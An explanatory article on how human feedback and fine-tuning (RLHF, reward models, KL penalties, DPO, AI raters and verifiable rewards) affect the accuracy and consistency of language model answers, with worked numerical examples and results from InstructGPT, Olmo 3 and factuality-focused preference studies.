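# Human feedback and fine-tuning for more accurate and consistent language model answers, and what they cost in variety

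## What is wrong with an untuned model's answers, and what is human feedback meant to change?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. After this first round of learning, called pretraining, the program is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. Developers then put it through further rounds of training, called post-training, to turn it into an assistant that people can ask questions. Much of the material for post-training comes from human judgement. People record which of the model's answers they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely.

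The best-known early example of fine-tuning with human feedback is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Developers hope this tuning will reduce errors and make models more predictable, and users want both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

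### How a model produces text

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The pick is usually a weighted random draw, known as sampling, so the same question can receive different answers. Because each prediction depends on the tokens already picked, one unlucky pick early on can change the whole answer.

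A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Whether a medical answer is correct can depend on the random draw. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets the mutated protein KRAS G12C. Asked for the drug's target under identical instructions, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model's probabilities for the last letter are 60% for C, 30% for D and 10% for V. At temperature 1, the model samples with those probabilities. The probability of C rises to 78% at temperature 0.5 and falls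 to 47% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of C approaches 100%.

Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, though. At temperature 0, a model that ranked D first would name the wrong protein every time. Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent without any human feedback, but it makes the errors more consistent too. It can also make answers less accurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how models describe the likelihood of events in words, and found that a higher temperature made the descriptions match the true probabilities slightly better but made them considerably less consistent. Moving C above D requires changing the model's probabilities themselves, which takes training.

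### Why a base model is erratic

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token in existing text. On the web, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question, a set of exam options or a wrong forum reply, so a base model may plausibly continue a question with any of these.

Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what a list in it was for. The model returned four multiple-choice options without choosing one, though it did answer the question about half the time. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it generated the claim that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. The team chose these prompts to illustrate such failures, and warns that the samples understate GPT-3's ability because the prompts didn't set up a question-and-answer format.

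Larger and later base models behave similarly. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same base model, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops. Both models named the right president, and post-training changed what came after the name.

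*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) is a collection of English and Czech texts that models wrote by continuing the openings of existing texts. Base models needed only the opening, but tuned models tended to analyse it, summarise it or answer questions about it unless a prompt asked them to continue it.

### Wrong, inconsistent, and wrong with confidence

A model's answers can be unreliable in three ways: they can be false, they can contradict each other, and they can lack any warning that they may be wrong. A small test in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) showed all three. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, for Kalai's birthday, and asked it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, each time without a warning. The true date is in autumn.

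The plainest of these faults is falsehood, which begins in pretraining and can arise even when the training text contains no false statements. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves this by using the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the model's probabilities fit its training text reasonably well, its rate of false output is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that the classifier can learn, so it can recognize only those that appeared in the training text. In a simplified setting, the proof implies that if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the base model should state false birthdays at least a fifth of the time.

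Models also make errors when they have all the information they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The team attributes this to the common association between short distances and walking, which outweighs the need to bring the car. All the models tested were tuned, and their error rates on 500 everyday questions of this type ranged from 3.6% for the Gemini model to 36.4% for the DeepSeek model. What feedback can do about an error probably depends on its cause. Training may get a model to use a fact it already has, but if the model never saw a person's birthday, the best it can learn is to say that it doesn't know, and a judge has to be willing to reward that answer.

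Consistency has to be measured separately from accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues, who study agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), run each task repeatedly, take the share of successes *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Constant failure gets the top score because it is predictable, and the team designed its measures to be independent of accuracy.

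A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Models often fall short of this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering by models from six laboratories and had them state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Before the scores were adjudicated, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) came with a confidence of 80 or more. After provisional adjudication, the share fell to about half. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

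### Consistent and still wrong

Consistency is only a partial reason to trust a language model's answer. Farquhar and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, such as the changing sotorasib answer, but not for errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception. Asking the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers can expose a confabulation, but it can't expose a misconception that the model repeats each time.

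Models often repeat the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in tuned models of nine sizes, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the stored numbers that determine a model's probabilities). As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Rewording the question doesn't always correct repeated errors either. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), Google's small Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option on 77 of 200 medical questions under all five prompt styles.

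In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the samples agreed in 77% of the entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in only 62% of entries but was about as accurate. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but weakly (between 0.20 and 0.59). Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate probability on a single answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though the study did not isolate the cause. If this is correct, a developer could see consistency rise after tuning and mistake it for a gain in accuracy.

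### Whose judgements, and what they change

In human-in-the-loop feedback, people judge a system's output, and their judgements affect what the system does next. Much of this feedback comes from hired labellers, who write example answers and rank the model's answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Before a release, developers also bring in expert testers, such as doctors or security specialists, to look for failures that a general labeller would miss. Ouyang and colleagues similarly proposed that labellers search for the model's worst behaviour and that the developer add what they find to the training data.

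After a model is released, users judge its answers by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons or by voting in side-by-side tests. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from anonymous models.

Much everyday feedback never changes the model. A user who objects that a date is wrong may get a better second answer, because the objection is now part of the text that the model continues. An editor who corrects a draft improves only that draft. In both cases the model's parameters stay the same, so the next person to ask about the date can get the same wrong answer. The parameters change only when a developer collects these judgements and trains the model on them.

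The effect extends well beyond the answers people judged. InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Unwanted habits can spread too. On the pumpkin question, InstructGPT no longer mentioned the magnet, but it wrote a long paragraph on why nobody can predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one can know.

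Lambert describes the usual order of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model first learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example answers. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicted human approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes the model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common substitute, uses the preference data without a reward model. Many recent models then undergo reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program instead of a person checks the answers, for example in mathematics.

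Fine-tuning on human feedback is suspected of making a model's prose read as uniform and mechanical, with the same phrasing and the same few ideas whatever the prompt. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) states that tuning models to follow prompts also changes their linguistic profile.

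## How does a human judgement become a change in the model?

Developers change a language model's parameters by gradient descent. A program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's probabilities fit the training data badly. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. To use a human judgement, developers must therefore express it as a number that training can raise or lower. OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT turned example answers, rankings and scores into such numbers, and most later methods simplify that procedure or replace parts of it.

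### What OpenAI collected for InstructGPT

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT in OpenAI's online Playground. Ouyang and colleagues kept at most 200 from any one user. People rarely typed instructions into plain GPT-3, so for the first version the team asked its contractors to write prompts. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customers' prompts, compared with about 18% for classification and question-answering, so much of the feedback concerned tasks with many good answers.

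The team used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote a good answer to each, and training raised the probability the model gives each token of that answer. After one pass through the data, the model was getting worse at predicting example answers it hadn't seen. The team continued to 16 passes because the extra passes improved human ratings.

For each of another 33,000 or so prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so this is a quick way to gather comparisons. But pairs from one ranking share many of the same answers. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned the particular examples too closely to predict new ones well. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

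The last 31,000 prompts had no human labels. The model answered them, and the reward model scored the answers. Once a reward model has learned from the rankings, it can score any number of new answers without another person reading them.

OpenAI could then repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current best model, training a new reward model on them and tuning again, but most of the comparisons for InstructGPT came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Lambert explains that fresh comparisons help because each model has its own writing patterns, and a judgement about one model's habits may have little bearing on another's. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Data companies deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and Lambert's example of a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. Buyers expect to throw out much of the early batches.

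A judgement also depends on the judge's instructions. During training, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness when it conflicted with other goals. In the final evaluation, it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so it tested the model partly on goals that had ranked lower in training.

### From comparisons to scores

A ranking shows that one answer is better than another but gives no score. The usual way to get scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each answer a score *r* and derives from two scores the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

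P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. It depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift all the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

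The team built the reward model from a language model that had already had supervised fine-tuning, replacing its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind, so the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order change its parameters most. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the model whose answers it scored had 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

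Ouyang and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicted the choices of new people. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. The reward model picked the answer that the held-out labellers preferred 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices it had trained on and 50% for guessing. Since the labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, the reward model predicted a new labeller's choice almost as well as another labeller could have. It still got about three choices in ten wrong, and the next stage of training uses its scores as the goal. Three years later, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best open reward models still performed poorly on most existing benchmarks.

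Two properties of these scores limit what a model can learn from them. First, they are relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and sometimes every answer is wrong. A labeller comparing two answers that both give the wrong birthday still has to choose, and may well pick the one that is written more clearly. If so, the reward model learns about style from the pair but nothing about the correct date.

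Bradley-Terry also gives each answer one score for everybody. If labellers choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the fitted gap between the two scores is 1, whether all of them lean slightly towards A or 73% firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of how preferences differ between people, names the question of whose feedback a developer uses as the first problem of RLHF. Labellers can also share a bias, which a reward model learns as readily as good judgement.

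### Rewarding the model without letting it drift

Once the reward model can score answers, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In the notation of the field, *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model under training gives that answer, and π_ref(*y*|*x*) the probability that the starting model gave it. The starting model, or reference model, is usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The goal is to maximise

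average of *r*(*x*,*y*) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the KL penalty, named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) over the answers the tuned model produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the program subtracts β times that logarithm from the score of each sampled answer. With β = 0.5, an answer that has become twice as likely as it was at the start loses 0.35 points, and one that has become ten times as likely loses 1.15.

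The model's output is a series of separate tokens, so a program can't directly calculate how a small change to the parameters would affect the score, as it can in supervised fine-tuning. Training therefore works by trial and error: the model answers a prompt and receives a score, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO also limits how much the model changes in each update.

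*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few high-scoring answers although many good ones exist. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a third term that rewarded the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered its results on some standard language tests.

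The objective has an exact solution. The best possible model, written π*, gives each answer the probability

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, π*(*y*|*x*) is proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*)·exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β). Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

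### Three answers to one question

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a factual question: a plain true one, a lively true one and a false one. The reward model gives both true answers 1 point and the false one −1, and β is 0.5. The formula's multiplying factor is then exp(2), or 7.39, for each true answer and exp(−2), or 0.135, for the false one.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Factor | Product | Probability after |
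|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, true | 45% | 1 | 7.39 | 3.325 | 59.6% |
| Lively, true | 30% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.217 | 39.8% |
| False | 25% | −1 | 0.135 | 0.034 | 0.6% |

Dividing each product by their sum, *Z* = 5.576, gives the last column. The false answer's probability falls from one in four to about one in 165. The probability it loses goes to the two true answers in proportion to what they had before, so the ratio between them stays at 3:2 and the lively answer remains in use.

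The penalty affects which model scores best. The starting model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so it scores 0.50 on the full objective. A model that always gave the plain true answer would get the maximum reward of 1, but the penalty for moving that far from the starting model would be 0.40, leaving a score of 0.60. The optimum in the table scores 0.86. Removing the last 0.6% of false answers while keeping the 3:2 ratio would lower the score slightly, so the optimum keeps them.

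With a larger β, training changes the model less. At β = 2, the false answer still has a probability of 10.9%. Unlike changing the temperature, training on rewards can change which answer is most likely.

The ratio between the true answers holds only because their rewards are equal. If the reward model gave the plain answer half a point more, the ratio at the optimum would be about 4:1 in favour of that answer. Real training also only approaches the optimum, because the program samples a tiny fraction of the possible answers and stops after a limited number of steps.

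### How DPO skips the reward model

RLHF in this form requires a developer to train a separate reward model and to generate new answers all through the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues avoided both by turning the formula for the optimum around. Solved for the reward, it reads

*r*(*x*,*y*) = β · log(π*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)) + β · log *Z*(*x*)

If a model is optimal for some reward, then, its own probabilities reveal what that reward was. The obstacle is *Z*(*x*), which is very expensive to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt. *Z*(*x*) is the same for both, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model. For a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, it is

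−log σ( β · log(π(*y*_w|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)) − β · log(π(*y*_l|*x*)/π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)) )

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the reward model's loss again, except that an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began.

We can check this with the three answers. The plain true answer rose from 45% to 59.6%, so its implied score is 0.5 × ln(59.6/45), or 0.14. The false answer fell from 25% to 0.6%, so its implied score is −1.86. The gap between the scores is 2, the same as the gap between the original rewards of 1 and −1. A gap of 2 corresponds to judges choosing the true answer over the false one 88% of the time, and a model that learned from comparisons with that preference strength would end up with the same probabilities as the RLHF optimum.

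Training on each pair makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The pair's weight, which scales this change, depends on how wrong the model currently is. Before training, all implied scores are zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 once the model scores the preferred answer 2 points ahead, and rises to 0.88 if it scores the rejected answer 2 points ahead. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without these weights could make the model's output degenerate. The loss has no separate term for the KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty enters through the reference model's probabilities.

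In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO did, and equalled or beat it at summarising and single-turn dialogue. The proof that both methods have the same optimum assumes that judges' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training fits those preferences fully. An RLHF model generates new answers during training and has them scored, while DPO in its basic form learns only from the pairs already in the data set. If those pairs came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, so that the reference model resembles the source of the data.

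### What to ask the judge for

Rankings became standard partly because most people find it easier to recognise the better of two answers than to write a good one. But rankings carry little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and a complete ranking of nine conveys at most about 18 bits. On many labelling screens, judges rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a scale of five or eight points, but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain preference before training the reward model.

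Developers can also train a model on other forms of feedback. Some algorithms can train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, without paired answers. If a judge marks which words in an answer are wrong, a developer can apply the penalty only to those tokens. A corrected answer can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, or as the preferred answer in a pair with the original.

A written comment is harder to use, because no simple loss corresponds to "you left out why she moved". Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, turned such comments into training data for a model that summarised Reddit posts. A person described the most important shortcoming of a summary, a language model used the comment to write five revised versions, and a model picked the one that best incorporated it. The team then fine-tuned the summariser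 on the chosen revisions. The method depends on a model that can act on a comment. In a simple test of this ability, removing particular words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced the exact target 38.5% of the time and the next largest version 8.2%.

Comments and comparisons worked better together than either did alone. The team trained a reward model on comparisons, used it to score 64 summaries from the comment-trained model, and kept the one with the highest score. Human evaluators preferred the summaries chosen this way to human-written ones about 51% of the time.

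Programming allows a stricter test, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, asked people to explain what was wrong with faulty Python programs that a small model had written. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned to make repairs, rewrote the programs in line with the explanations, and the team kept only the repairs that passed. After fine-tuning on just 78 of these repairs, the original model solved 36% of the test tasks at the first attempt, up from 26%. Fine-tuning on human-written repairs gave 33%, but with 100 test tasks, that three-point difference is too small to mean much. Fine-tuning on the data set's official solutions gave 22%, worse than no fine-tuning.

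Chen and colleagues suspect that the official solutions did badly because they looked less like the model's own code, so training on them forced larger changes. A repaired program kept most of the model's code and changed the faulty part. But feedback of this quality is expensive. Annotators took an average of 27 minutes to write an explanation and a repair for each program, at a cost of $23 per program.

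The most direct comparison between forms of feedback concerns models that describe video. In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) asked people to spend up to half an hour checking descriptions of short clips. Each of the 136 participants in the final sample used only one of four methods: answering yes or no, marking wrong words, correcting wrong words or writing freely. The researchers then fine-tuned two video models on each kind of feedback and tested whether the models could tell accurate descriptions from inaccurate ones.

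| Feedback | Accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Accuracy of Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words corrected | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free-text feedback worked best for both models, and yes/no feedback did surprisingly well for the little time it took. Marking which words were wrong was no better than yes/no feedback for one model and worse for the other. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong, which adds noise.

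These figures need caution, partly because the test used only ten clips. The prompts the team describes also placed the person's feedback next to the description, so a model shown "the user answered no" may have needed to learn little about video. The results probably reflect how clearly each form conveys a correction more than how well a model would do later without help. Text models may also respond differently.

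The findings about the people are more reliable. Everyone sped up as the session went on, and quality fell in the last quarter. Free text had the highest quality scores for most of the session, but it fell most steeply and ended below both marking and correcting. A developer who pays for long shifts of written comments may get lower quality than they would expect from a short trial.

Shahriari and colleagues also tried to save effort by having a language model expand the shorter forms into full sentences. Expanding corrections raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82%, but expanding yes/no answers lowered it from 65% to 26% because the language model added plausible reasons that the person had never given.

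### AI raters and automatic checks

None of the losses described above requires a human judge. A language model can also compare two answers, and a program can check a sum. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from an AI rater costs less than a cent. Lambert says AI feedback has become the default, though the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

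An early large-scale version was Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model judges answers against them. The model first criticises and revises its own answers using a principle, which produces examples for supervised fine-tuning. It then compares pairs of answers against the principles, which produces preference data. In a more recent variant, a model writes a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt, and answers are marked against it.

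AI raters agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way to generate preference data, checked this on 300 pairs of answers. Human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Agreement between people and AI raters was close to 80% in some comparisons and reached 90% in others. The AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. That makes their labels less noisy, but if they share a mistake, adding more of them won't average it out. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while AI preferences are biased but have little noise.

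Some developers therefore divide the work between people and models. *Hybrid preferences*, from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method that learns to predict which comparisons benefit most from a human judge. These tended to involve moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Simple cases may not need a person, and very complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model.

The share of judgements made by people rather than machines across the industry is unknown. Lambert says this about the latest models, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but reveal little about how they use it. The clearest figures come from open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In reinforcement learning for the version that reasons at length before answering, programs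 checked the answers to 83,482 of 104,869 prompts, or 80%. They compared mathematical results with a reference answer, ran code against tests and verified that answers obeyed stated constraints. A language model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, scored the answers to the other 20%.

Nobody ranked answers for the preference stage either. The Olmo team made 200,000 pairs of answers, taking the preferred one from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family. Olmo's performance fell when the team had it imitate more of the strong model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, but improved when the team trained it on the contrast between those answers and worse ones. People still wrote many of the original prompts and some of the reference answers. The team also tried out candidate versions by hand, in what it calls "vibe tests", before choosing which to keep.

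A check changes the model in much the same way as a reward score does. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each. If two of eight answers are correct and each correct answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero, so the program drops the group.

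The Olmo team left the KL penalty out of this stage, which it describes as common practice. Removing the penalty allows larger changes to the model, and the team reports that it did not destabilise training or lead the model to over-optimise its reward. But the formula for the optimum no longer applies. In the three-answer example without a penalty, every mixture of the two true answers earns the same reward of 1, even one with no lively answers, so the objective does not preserve the 3:2 ratio.

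## How much more accurate do the answers become?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI report that human feedback roughly halved the rate at which the company's model made things up, from 41% of answers for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. They measured this on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt. Labellers marked the answers that broke this rule.

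The test covered only summaries, extraction and questions about a supplied text, which made up about 9% of customers' prompts. The data were so sparse that the team pooled the results of models of different sizes.

For questions that come without a text, the team used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions. People judged whether each answer was both truthful and informative, because a model could score perfectly on truth alone by never committing to an answer. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were unsure, InstructGPT tended towards truthful but uninformative replies, and GPT-3 was worse at withholding answers.

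### What each stage of training contributed

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning affected InstructGPT's accuracy differently. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the model, gives separate figures for a version whose training stopped after supervised fine-tuning. The post reports a slightly lower hallucination rate for the finished model than the paper does.

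| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Training the model to imitate the contractors' answers cut hallucinations by four-fifths, but reinforcement learning then more than doubled them from that lower level. On these figures, a developer who cared only about summaries that stick to the source would have done better to stop after imitation. On TruthfulQA, however, the whole improvement came from reinforcement learning.

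The length of the answers may explain part of this. In a separate test for toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the version with only supervised fine-tuning produced very short or degenerate text, and a very short summary has little room for an invented detail. Labellers preferred the finished model's answers overall, and during training OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. In many of those comparisons, they could have chosen a fuller answer despite one unsupported detail, though OpenAI didn't test this explanation.

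InstructGPT also kept some faults that don't show in its average scores. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it generated an answer that treated the premise as true, in which some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. GPT-3's answer was just as absurd. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

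### The alignment tax

After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, an effect known as an alignment tax. Its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage; and on translation from French to English. OpenAI reduced all of these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still did worse on the other three.

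The team also tried a stronger KL penalty, which worked less well. The reward fell significantly, and the DROP and SQuAD results never fully recovered.

Fine-tuning on this scale can't add much knowledge. OpenAI used less than 2% as much computing power and data for it as for pretraining, and describes fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. That fits the TruthfulQA result. When the web text used in pretraining includes a misconception, it usually also includes the correction, so fine-tuning only has to make the correction the more likely answer.

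### Training aimed at facts

Training on ordinary preference data rewards truth only when the labeller notices it. A labeller might prefer a polished sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra", and the training would then make the error more likely. Researchers have tried several ways to reward accuracy directly. FactTune trains on answers ranked by factual accuracy. Mask-DPO marks which parts of an answer are wrong, so that training can reduce their weight. FLAME, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), scores factual accuracy and instruction-following separately.

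*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, F-DPO, which needs only a yes-or-no label for each answer. It changes DPO in two ways. The first change comes before training, when a program finds pairs in which the preferred answer contains a falsehood and the rejected one doesn't, and swaps the two answers. In the Australian example, "Canberra" becomes the preferred answer whatever the labeller chose.

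The second change gives more weight to pairs that differ in truth. In DPO, the gap between the two answers' implied scores is β·*m*. If the preferred answer is true and the rejected one false, F-DPO replaces *m* with *m* − λ, and the team set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, such a pair starts with a weight of almost 1, against 0.5 in ordinary DPO, and the weight stays above 0.5 until the true answer's implied score is 10 points higher than the false one's. If both answers are true, or both are false, F-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO.

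Chaduvula and colleagues began with a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, which people and models had judged. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or not. To get enough pairs of every type, the team then had a language model insert plausible falsehoods into correct answers. The final set had 45,000 pairs. The team trained each of seven open models, already tuned as assistants, once with ordinary DPO and once with F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini then graded the models' answers to new prompts from 0 to 10, and any answer below 5 counted as a hallucination.

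| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary preference training (DPO) made five of the seven models less accurate and helped only the two that had started with the most errors. The average error rate stayed at 22%. F-DPO lowered it to 11.6% and beat ordinary DPO on every model. However, Gemma-2-2B made more errors after F-DPO than before training, although the paper claims consistent improvement over the starting models. Qwen3-8B improved the most but became slightly less helpful.

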